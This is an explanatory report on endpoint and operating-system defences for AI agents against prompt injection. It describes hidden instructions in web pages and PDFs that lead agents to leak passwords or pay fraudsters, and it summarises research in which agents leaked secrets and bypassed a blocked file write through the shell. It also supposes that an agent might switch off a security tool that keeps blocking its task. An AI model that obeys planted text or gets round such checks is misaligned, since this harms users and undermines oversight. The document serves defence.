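In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, Shteinberg (2026) acknowledges that most security teams can't see what local agents do, because the agents run as ordinary processes with little context. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, a practitioner's guide to Defender, says that EDR often detects an action only after the agent has decided on it.

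### Telling the agent from the user

When an agent works in an employee's account, the operating system attributes its actions to the employee. If the log shows that someone in payroll opened 400 personnel files, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the employee opened them, asked an agent to do it, or was away while an agent followed a stranger's instructions.

Microsoft's principles for agents on Windows, published with the agent workspace preview in 2025, call for agents' actions to be distinguishable from users' actions. They also say that Windows should be able to verify what an agent did with a tamper-evident log. A common design for such a log gives each entry eᵢ a digest:

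hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's digest. Changing an old entry changes every digest after it, so anyone who has kept a recent digest elsewhere can detect the change. The log does not guarantee that an entry was true when it was written. If a harness wrongly records a stranger's instruction as the user's, the log preserves the mistake.

Giving an agent a separate account helps attribute actions to it. Microsoft said in June 2026 that Windows gives an isolated agent session its own identity, either on the computer or in Microsoft's identity service, Entra, and attributes everything in the session to that identity. Microsoft promised "full auditability" in the announcement but did not describe a tamper-evident log.

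A company can also respond more precisely when an agent has its own identity. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) says that security teams can restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee's access. An agent that clicks on the employee's real desktop, as Claude Cowork does, benefits much less, because the mail program it operates still runs under the employee's account.

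Even with perfect attribution, an investigator needs the content that prompted the action. To reconstruct what led to the mistaken e-mail, a company would have to keep the employee's request, the screenshots and the model's replies. The screenshots could contain medical messages or bank balances, so the archive would need strong protection.

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST treated much of this as unsettled in a concept paper on identity for software agents. It asked how agents could log their actions and intentions in a tamper-proof way, and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation.

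### What Microsoft has released

Agent 365 is Microsoft's service for listing, monitoring and controlling an organisation's agents. It works with Defender, the company's security software, and Intune, its device management service. Microsoft has released the main parts at different times:

| Feature | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agent 365 itself | Generally available since 1 May |
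| Discovery of local agents on Windows and macOS | Generally available since 29 October |
| Blocking prompt injection in local agents on Windows | Announced as generally available on 17 November |
| Entra identities for agents on other companies' platforms | Preview, with the rollout due to finish in December |
| A continuously updated risk rating for each agent | Preview |

When Microsoft launched Agent 365, discovery was available only as a preview (Microsoft, 2026). By late October, Defender could recognise more than 50 agents and connectors, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a Dark Reading article, reports 60 types of agent in November.

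The inventory shows which device an agent runs on, which user account it runs under, and which connectors it is set up to use. Defender can also detect settings that let an agent approve its own actions. An analyst could search for agents with these settings on the computers of people who can change the company's live systems, and create an alert for new ones.

Defender also maps what an agent could reach. In Shteinberg's example, ChatGPT's desktop app has no cloud permissions of its own, but it can use an employee's Amazon account to reach stored files, servers and an encryption key. The map shows the agent's ambient authority before anything goes wrong, but not which of those resources the current task needs.

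Discovery works for agents that Defender supports. A developer's home-made harness might appear only as the Python program that runs it.

### Inspecting the agent's own messages

Defender's newer protection tries to detect prompt injection before it leads to an action. It relies on hooks, points at which an agent pauses and passes information to another program. Microsoft describes three checks:

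1. Defender scans the user's request.
2. Before the agent uses a tool, Defender scans the proposed action.
3. After the tool returns a result, Defender scans the result for planted instructions.

For example, a coding agent might open a documentation page containing a hidden instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside address. Defender should detect the instruction in the returned page and block the action. An administrator can instead choose audit mode, which raises an alert but lets the agent continue.

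When an agent has hooks that call Defender's scanner, Defender gets much better evidence than a list of process starts. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* found that GitHub's Copilot command-line agent called the scanner at five points, with a 12-second limit on each call. Defender doesn't get this evidence from agents without hooks.

For some of those agents, Defender can inspect network traffic to the model instead. *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* explains that this does not work if the agent accepts only particular security certificates or uses HTTP/3, a newer web protocol. In *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, independent analyst Miller (2026) described the coverage in June as a "narrow but important range" of agents.

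Computer-use agents are particularly difficult for endpoint security tools to monitor. The *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview* guide lists Claude Desktop only in its Code mode and ChatGPT Desktop only in its Chat mode. Microsoft's overview discusses malicious text but does not mention text inside screenshots. The agent's proposed action may also be only "left click at 512, 742". To evaluate it, a scanner would need information about what was at those coordinates and whether the user wanted the agent to click it.

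### Can antivirus block prompt injection?

Microsoft says Defender provides real-time protection against prompt injection, including for consumers. The antivirus company Bitdefender launched a free Mac tool called AI Guardian in October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting* that AI Guardian blocks prompt injection, altered connector tools and unauthorised use of passwords.

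There appears to be no published measurement of how often either product catches an attack or interrupts legitimate work. Microsoft's overview gives no detection rate and advises customers to check accuracy in audit mode before turning on blocking. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* describes watching Defender's scanner run without testing it with an attack, and warns that the exercise is not proof of detection coverage.

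Microsoft provides a demonstration prompt that should trigger an alert. It contains a fixed code, so it probably works like the harmless test file that antivirus companies use to confirm their software is on. Blocking it would be little evidence that the tool can block an attack with new wording. One reader of the *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview* guide reported that the prompt raised no alert even with everything enabled, though a configuration problem could explain that.

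The closest measurements come from other detectors. In Anthropic's coding test, described earlier, injection detectors cut an adaptive attacker's successes by about two-fifths. Defender might do better or worse, but the result makes it plausible that a detector can substantially reduce successful attacks without stopping a persistent attacker.

False alarms matter as much. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and a scanner wrongly flags one in a thousand. The security team would receive 100 false alerts a day, and in block mode employees would face 100 unnecessary interruptions. The company could respond by excluding the agents that cause the most alerts from scanning, but those may also be the agents that read the most outside content.

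*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) presents detection as one part of a defense that also separates untrusted text from instructions and limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

*Microsoft's November announcement* on its *defender news* page puts an unexplained asterisk after "generally available," which leaves the product's status slightly unclear. Customers should check the support list for their agent and version before relying on the feature.

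### How established controls carry over

Least privilege, which means giving each program or person only the access a job requires, carries over best to computer-use agents because it works even when nobody detects the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and advised designers to limit what a misled system can do.

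Application allowlists let only approved programs run. According to Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, macOS 27 lets organisations write such lists for the Macs they manage, identifying programs by their developer's signature or a hash of their code. ThreatRoundup reports that Windows administrators can restrict unapproved agents through Intune and Microsoft Execution Containers.

An allowlist can keep an unknown agent off a company laptop. It can also stop some malicious programs that an approved agent downloads, but it may miss a script that runs inside an approved program such as Python. It has no effect when an approved agent sends the wrong file through an approved mail program.

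Device management can enforce safer settings across a company. An administrator might forbid automatic approval on most computers and allow it only in a disposable virtual machine. This prevents a hurried employee from turning off approval prompts to finish a task.

Many security teams organise their alerts around MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its Input Capture entry covers fake login windows and the recording of key presses, Clipboard Data covers reading copied text, and Input Injection covers simulated keystrokes. Analysts can use these entries to look for malware that spies on an agent, but a computer-use agent also reads the clipboard and simulates keystrokes in normal use.

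MITRE's earlier advice on clipboard monitoring recognised that many legitimate programs read the clipboard, so it suggested looking for other suspicious activity or activity not driven by the user. The second check is much less useful with an agent, because the user has deliberately let it act on their behalf. If a company turns off these alerts for the agent, an attacker who misleads the agent can use it to read the clipboard without triggering them. A narrower rule could allow the agent to access the clipboard during an assigned task and raise an alert at other times.

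### Who controls security software on a Mac

Some Mac security tools need the accessibility permission, which lets a program read and operate other apps. Before macOS 27, an organisation could grant it by sending a configuration profile to its computers, without employees seeing a prompt.

Apple replaced this method with a request for consent. The organisation specifies which permissions an app needs, and macOS shows them in one prompt when the user first opens the app. The prompt gives the organisation's name and reason and preselects "Allow". The user can still choose "Not Now", and macOS then asks about each permission separately.

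Developers objected in a thread on Apple's forum, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*. One said its security software needed the Accessibility permission for its core functions, so an employee could disable them by declining. Another, whose monitoring program runs in the background without a window, could not see how a prompt tied to opening an app would appear.

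In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an administrator said that employees could now switch off security controls silently, so the administrator's company had to write its own scripts to detect this. An Apple engineer replied to the developers that Apple wanted "the user to be in control here".

The developers' tests gave different results as Apple changed the system:

| Version tested | Reported result |
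|---|---|
| Beta 5, first developer | The old profile installed and looked valid, but macOS ignored the accessibility grant |
| Beta 5, second developer, on an erased Mac | The grant worked until the user switched it off, and switching it back on did not restore access |
| Beta 6 | The grant worked, but an attempt to monitor input caused a new prompt |
| Later test, version not stated | With a further permission in the profile, the grant worked without that prompt, and the user could switch it off and on |

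Another developer reproduced the last result. The Apple engineer had said beta 6 fixed important bugs and that Apple was still working on others, which may explain some of the differences.

Apple released macOS 27 in September. It is fairly clear that users can withdraw the permission in the released version, because Apple intended this and both developers and administrators describe it. It is less clear whether the old profiles can still grant it. According to Apple's documentation, version 27.0 removed that ability, but it worked in the last test in the thread.

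Administrators were still seeing prompts just after the release, according to posts in the discussion dmccluskey started. One poster recommended a new settings template from Jamf, which makes device management software, and another said the prompts were gone in version 27.2. A company would be unwise to rely on the old profiles for security, and it would have to test again when version 27.3 splits the permission in two.

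Apple has a good reason to involve the user. The permission that lets a security tool watch an agent also lets the tool read private messages and control other apps. If an attacker takes over the tool, it becomes as dangerous as a hijacked agent, and a company may have installed it on all of its Macs.

If an employee can switch off a security tool in System Settings, an agent working on the same desktop may be able to click the same switch, unless macOS asks for a password or rejects software-generated clicks there. Even when it isn't under attack, the agent might do this to get around a security tool that kept blocking its task, as Claude got around other restrictions in the incidents Anthropic reported.

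Narrower permissions would reduce the conflict. The background monitoring program uses accessibility access only to read the front window's title, and its developer says everything else works without special permissions. Apple's Endpoint Security interface already lets tools monitor processes and files without letting them operate other apps. It requires Full Disk Access, which administrators could still grant by profile in beta 5. If Apple also offered a read-only way to get window titles, the program would no longer need permission to click and type in other apps.

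## Which layer should enforce input integrity

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice for $480, which arrived as a PDF. The agent opens the PDF, copies the account number, pastes it into a form on the bank's website, types the amount and clicks "Pay". Whether anyone should trust that click depends on three questions:

- **Origin:** Did the click come from the agent?
- **Observation:** Did the agent see what was really there?
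- **Purpose:** Does the payment serve the user's request?

Each of these can fail independently. A hostile program can click "Pay" itself, another window can cover the button after the agent has looked, or the agent can read a fake invoice correctly and pay it. A measure that addresses one question often does nothing for the other two, so where a check belongs depends on which part of the system has the information to answer each question.

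### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains how to decide where a check belongs. Its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk fault, a software error, a memory fault, the network or a crash could damage the copy, and a more reliable network removes only one of these risks. The program should have the receiving computer read the finished copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's contents) and send it back to be compared with the original's checksum. This catches damage wherever it happened. With this check, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries.

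More generally, a function belongs in the application, at the ends of the system, when only the application has the knowledge to perform it "completely and correctly". Lower layers can do part of the job to improve performance, but the application shouldn't depend on them for the result.

Programmers at MIT assumed their data was reliable because their network checked it on its way from one gateway computer to the next. But nothing protected the data inside the gateways, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the owners had to compare them with old listings by hand. An agent's developer could make a similar mistake. The operating system might deliver every click correctly, but the bank could still pay the wrong account because another program had changed the clipboard a few seconds earlier.

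The operating system has the best information about where a click came from, because each generated click reaches it from a particular process. The agent's software could instead sign each payment with a secret key for the bank to check, but the signature would prove little without the operating system's protection, because a hostile program in the same account might read the key or operate the agent's software.

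No single layer has all the information about what the agent saw. The operating system can identify the program that drew a window and the browser can identify the website, but only the bank can say what its "Pay" button will do. In a check modelled on the checksum, the bank would therefore return the account number and amount it was about to use before moving any money. The agent's software would compare them with the ones the agent had chosen, and the bank would go ahead only if they matched.

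Only the user can say for certain whether a payment serves their request. Saltzer and colleagues warn that designers must identify the ends carefully, and compare a phone call with a recorded message. Prompt delivery matters more than perfect sound in a call because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word, but accuracy matters more in a recording because the listener can't ask. Whether the user is present matters for payments too. A user at the desk can check the payee's name and object. If the user is away, the agent has only the original request, and a request like "pay the plumber's invoice" doesn't include an account number to check the payment against.

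The end-to-end argument has limits when someone is trying to cheat. A checksum catches accidental damage, but a fraudster who wrote the invoice controls the document that the agent would check the payment against. Rickard writes in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark returned to the subject in 2000, when the internet had many users who might not have others' interests at heart. The original paper also accepted a separate reason for controls at lower layers. A network might encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from leaking information, even if well-behaved programs already encrypt their own. Isolating an agent is justified for the same reason, because it limits the damage when the agent's own checks fail.

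### The model

Anthropic's training and classifiers put part of the defence in the model, which processes both the user's request and the invoice. It can detect that a bill for a new boiler doesn't match a request to pay for a repaired tap, or that a sentence about forwarding e-mails doesn't belong in an invoice. An operating system cannot make these judgements about purpose. The model can also make them in any program, without help from that program's developer.

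Anthropic uses other safeguards besides the model, and persistent attackers still sometimes succeed. More fundamentally, the model has to judge the invoice after reading it, by which time the invoice may already have misled it.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compares models to company insiders in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). Even without malice, any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies already identify their insiders, limit their privileges and log their activity. Nadella wants similar controls on models, placed outside the models themselves, and calls for separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

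Under Nadella's principles, no model should verify its own work, and every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. The organisation using a model should decide what it can access and do. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task, and people affected by a failure should be told promptly. Nadella also wants models' reasoning to be visible but does not consider it dependable evidence. Using one model to check another can help, but may produce only "nested black boxes".

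Microsoft would profit from this approach because it sells operating systems, identity services and security software. But the idea is much older than those products, and Nadella traces it to the 1970s, the decade of Anderson's reference monitor. The emergency stop suits an agent that works for hours, but it is the weaker part of the plan for a task like the invoice, because a bank transfer may finish before anyone can react.

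### The agent's own software

The harness carries out every action the model requests, so it can apply fixed rules whatever the model decides. *Secure your app*, a talk from Apple's 2026 developer conference, shows how to do this with the Foundation Models framework, which lets developers build agents into their apps. The framework can run a check each time the model requests a tool and block the tool if the check fails. In Apple's example, an app for tea drinkers asks the user before buying tea. Apple recommends fixed rules as a baseline because they are easier to audit. It also suggests marking untrusted text for the model, but warns that an attacker may find wording that cancels the marking.

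Two papers from 2026 take this position further and analyse agents as if they were operating systems. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted user and the agent's software as the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. The agent's software should therefore remain secure when planted text misleads the model, just as an operating system should when a user falls for a phishing e-mail.

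The researchers looked for nine standard protections in four open-source agents. They then tried 16 attacks, up to three times each, using messages to the agent and malicious add-ons. Leaving out attacks that did not apply, the results were:

| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 of 16 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective container | 11 of 16 |
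| Nanobot | Small codebase | 7 of 15 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a priority | 7 of 12 |

All four agents revealed one user's secret to another user and sent unsolicited messages to other people. None of them kept data from different tools separate, because everything went into the same context. Sandboxing worked better, and the three agents that used it blocked 13 of 15 attempts to get at the agent's code, instructions, settings and stored secrets.

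When Pirch and colleagues replaced the Qwen model from their main tests with GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks. They did not rewrite the OpenClaw attacks for the stronger model, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Even so, a good model seems to help more when the software around it offers less protection.

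Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, studied coding agents. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, normally reserved for the core of the operating system. The researchers took 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each:

| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Carried over intact | 11 |
| Present, but dependent on the model's cooperation or easy to bypass | 26 |
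| Present, but working differently | 14 |
| Missing | 65 |

Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as resource limits and logs that the agent cannot alter. In about three years, agents had gained most of an operating system's functions without most of its safeguards. These results are partly a matter of judgement, since 84 of the 116 rest on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. The researchers changed two of their verdicts after testing 25 mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

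When resuming a saved session, all three agents accepted a forged record as a message from the user, although an attacker would need to be able to edit the user's files to plant one. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the agent's working folder, but the model wrote a file there through the command line in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

Li and colleagues also graded defences by Anderson's three requirements. Rules written into the model's instructions failed all three, because the model may ignore them, injected text may override them, and nobody can verify in advance how the model will respond. Checks outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass, but only on the routes they cover, and an agent that can click has many routes. If its software blocks payments on the bank's website, the agent might still be able to pay through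 an accounting program.

### How far the comparison with operating systems holds

An operating system can mark an area of memory as data, and the processor then will not execute anything stored there. A language model has no equivalent, because instructions and data reach it in one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues say that training and filtering help but do not create a dependable boundary. They suggest labelling untrusted text with its source, tracking where it goes and checking the resulting actions outside the model.

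Labels would help with some malicious invoices. If a user asks for a summary of a PDF and hidden text tells the agent to send money, the software could apply a rule that text from a PDF can never start a payment. But when the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the PDF, and the plumber's number would have the same label as a fraudster's.

Other operating system defences don't carry over to agents because agents lack something each defence depends on. Li and colleagues point out that an agent writes its own log, so investigators may have no independent record. Errors reach the model as ordinary text, so whoever writes an error message can influence what the agent does next. Agents also lack a trusted clock. In all 15 runs, they accepted a false time from a tool, and a false time could make an expired certificate look valid.

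The comparison is weaker still for agents that click through a desktop, which neither paper tested. A system call has a name and a defined set of values, so a kernel can check a request to write to a particular file against a list of permissions. A click has only a position, so the agent's software has to work out what the application will do with it before applying a similar rule.

### The application

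Applications can solve that problem by offering structured commands in place of buttons. A payment command would specify the account, amount and reference. An application could also offer an agent some commands and withhold others. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to draft e-mails but not send them. The essay proposes a system service, or broker, that collects the commands each application offers, checks the agent's permissions and keeps a record.

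Apple's App Intents are the most developed example from a major platform owner. An app describes the actions it can perform, and Siri's model can choose among them. Apple assigns a risk to each standard type of action, rating deletion as riskier than setting a timer, for example. Before an action runs, the system considers both this rating and the current situation. If the overall risk is high, it asks the user to confirm and runs the action only if they do. Apple also sets a default rule for whether an action can run while the device is locked, which developers can make stricter but not weaker.

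Structured commands don't establish whether an action serves the user's purpose, as Apple acknowledges. The model still chooses the command and fills in the values, so injected text can make it choose the wrong command, or the right command with the wrong value, such as sending an attacker a message meant for the user's mother. A payment to a fraudster's account would still be a valid command. Chen and colleagues add that structured commands often make logging easier but make each mistake more serious, because a single command can do the work of many clicks.

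Coverage is another weakness, since each developer has to do the work and the platform has to support the action. Apple (2026) said in a Q&A with engineers that an app must use one of its predefined formats, called schemas, to work with the new Siri. A developer pointed out that finance had no schema. A bank can still offer its own commands through Shortcuts, Apple's automation app, but the new Siri would have no standard way to pay the plumber.

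Developers have also asked for better records. One asked in *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions* whether an app could show users what Siri had done for them and when. An Apple engineer referred the question to another forum. A separate request, *Enhancement*, proposes a system check that could allow, block or question each command before it runs and would keep a receipt.

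### The operating system and the layers beneath it

Microsoft argues for controls that the agent cannot influence, which is a reason to enforce input integrity in the operating system rather than in the agent's own software. Separate sessions and protected prompts work even for old applications whose developers will never add structured commands. The operating system could also pass a reliable label to the application with each click, as macOS partly does.

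But the operating system has little information about the purpose of an action. It handles a payment to a plumber and a payment to a fraudster in the same way. Even a perfect label on the input would identify only the agent, so the bank would still not know whether the user or an instruction in a PDF had prompted the payment. Modern operating systems are also too large to test completely, so some of their checks will contain mistakes.

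Not-a-Bot and Gyrus put the check in a hypervisor or in hardware, which addresses this last weakness because the trusted layer can be small. However, this layer has the least information about what an action means. It handles key presses, pixels and network traffic, which do not by themselves show what a payment is for. It is better suited to isolating the agent and protecting its cryptographic keys than to judging its payments.

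### Four faults in one payment

The plumber's invoice can go wrong in four ways that involve different boundaries. Assume that the agent starts out on the user's own desktop and that a hostile program is running there too:

- **Altered clipboard:** The program replaces the account number after the agent copies it.
- **Overlaid button:** The program puts its own window over the "Pay" button just before the click.
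- **Injected text:** The PDF contains hidden text that gives a fraudster's account as the plumber's new one.
- **Outside command:** The program sends the agent a second task, to pay someone else, and makes it look like the user's.

The table shows what each layer could do with known techniques, whether or not current products use them. "Prevent" means the layer can stop the fault itself, "limit" means it can make harm less likely or smaller, and "record" means it can only help someone find out afterwards.

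| Layer | Altered clipboard | Overlaid button | Injected text | Outside command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | **Limit:** it can compare the form with the invoice, but may misread a digit | **Record:** the window appears after the screenshot, so the model sees it only after the click | **Limit:** training makes the model less likely to believe the text | **Limit:** it may question an odd task, but cannot verify the sender |
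| Agent's software | **Prevent:** it can enter the number directly from the PDF without using the clipboard | **Limit:** it can check the screen again, but a short gap remains | **Limit:** it can ask the user about unfamiliar accounts, but the user may approve a false one | **Limit:** it can require a key from the sender, but the program may steal the key |
| Application | **Prevent:** a structured command carries the number without the clipboard | **Prevent:** a structured command has no button to cover | **Limit:** the bank can delay a first payment to a new account | **Limit:** the same delay applies, but payments to known accounts go through |
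| Operating system | **Prevent:** a separate session has its own clipboard, if sharing is off | **Prevent:** a program in the user's session cannot draw in the agent's | **Record:** it can log that the agent opened the PDF, but cannot judge the text | **Prevent:** it can ask the user to confirm each task on a screen that programs cannot click |
| Hypervisor or hardware | **Prevent:** a virtual machine has its own clipboard, if sharing is off | **Prevent:** a program outside the virtual machine cannot draw inside it | **Record:** it can save the network traffic, but not the reason for the payment | **Limit:** it can confirm that someone was typing, but not that they typed this task |

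Several layers can prevent the first two faults, so a developer can choose whichever takes the least work. The outside command is harder to prevent, because the user needs a channel for sending the agent tasks and a hostile program will try to use the same channel. Only a protected confirmation screen stops it fully, and no system described so far provides one for agents' tasks.

No layer can prevent the injected text from causing a wrong payment, and some protections may weaken others. If the agent's software reads the account number directly from the PDF's text, it avoids the clipboard but may pick up hidden text that a screenshot would not show. Comparing the PDF's text with a screenshot would expose hidden text, but it would not detect a fake invoice with the wrong number printed in plain view.

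The best remaining check uses information the fraudster didn't supply. If the user has paid this plumber before, the agent's software can compare the new account number with the old one and stop if they differ. For a new supplier, the user could phone to confirm the number. This is ordinary advice for avoiding invoice fraud, and it works for agents too.

### What stricter checks would cost

A bank could refuse all clicks that software generates, but this would block people who use voice control, eye tracking or an on-screen keyboard as well as many agents, because these tools generate clicks too. Windows makes an exception for approved assistive tools, but an agent can also qualify for that exception. A more specific label for assistive tools would reveal to every application that the user probably has a disability. Developers who hide buttons from the accessibility tree to keep agents out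 would also hide them from screen readers.

Asking the user more often also has a drawback. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of approving requests and grant more access than a program needs, which malicious add-ons can exploit.

Confirmation prompts work better when they are reserved for risky actions. If a small business pays 40 invoices a month, two of them to new suppliers, a prompt for every payment would soon become routine. A prompt for each new account would appear only twice a month and would cover the riskiest payments. Apple also bases confirmations on risk, although risk can be hard to judge. For example, Apple notes that injected text could set a timer's label to a new instruction, which the model would read when the user later asked for a list of timers. The system therefore considers the situation as well as the type of action. Developers can also set confirmations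 themselves, according to a forum answer, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

Stronger checks in the operating system also give the company that owns it more say over which agents people can use. In the same question-and-answer session, a developer noted that one app cannot directly run another's App Intents and has to go through Siri or Shortcuts. Apple's engineers answered that a system orchestrator coordinates actions across apps, and stressed privacy. As a result, Siri can use structured commands across many apps, while a competing agent may have to operate the same apps by clicking, with all the risks that involves.

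Application owners have similar power. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* mentions a legal dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, and Chinese apps that restricted ByteDance's phone agent over security concerns. The essay notes that users' content and information are among these companies' main assets, which also gives them a commercial reason to keep agents out. Outsiders can have difficulty telling which reason matters more.

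A platform owner could reduce this conflict by publishing its security requirements and applying them equally to its own agent. Any agent that met them could then use the same structured commands, and the user would choose which agent to trust. The owner would still have to exclude some agents, such as those that leak data, and would be excluding competitors by doing so. An outside body could hear appeals, but it would need enough technical access to check the owner's reasons.
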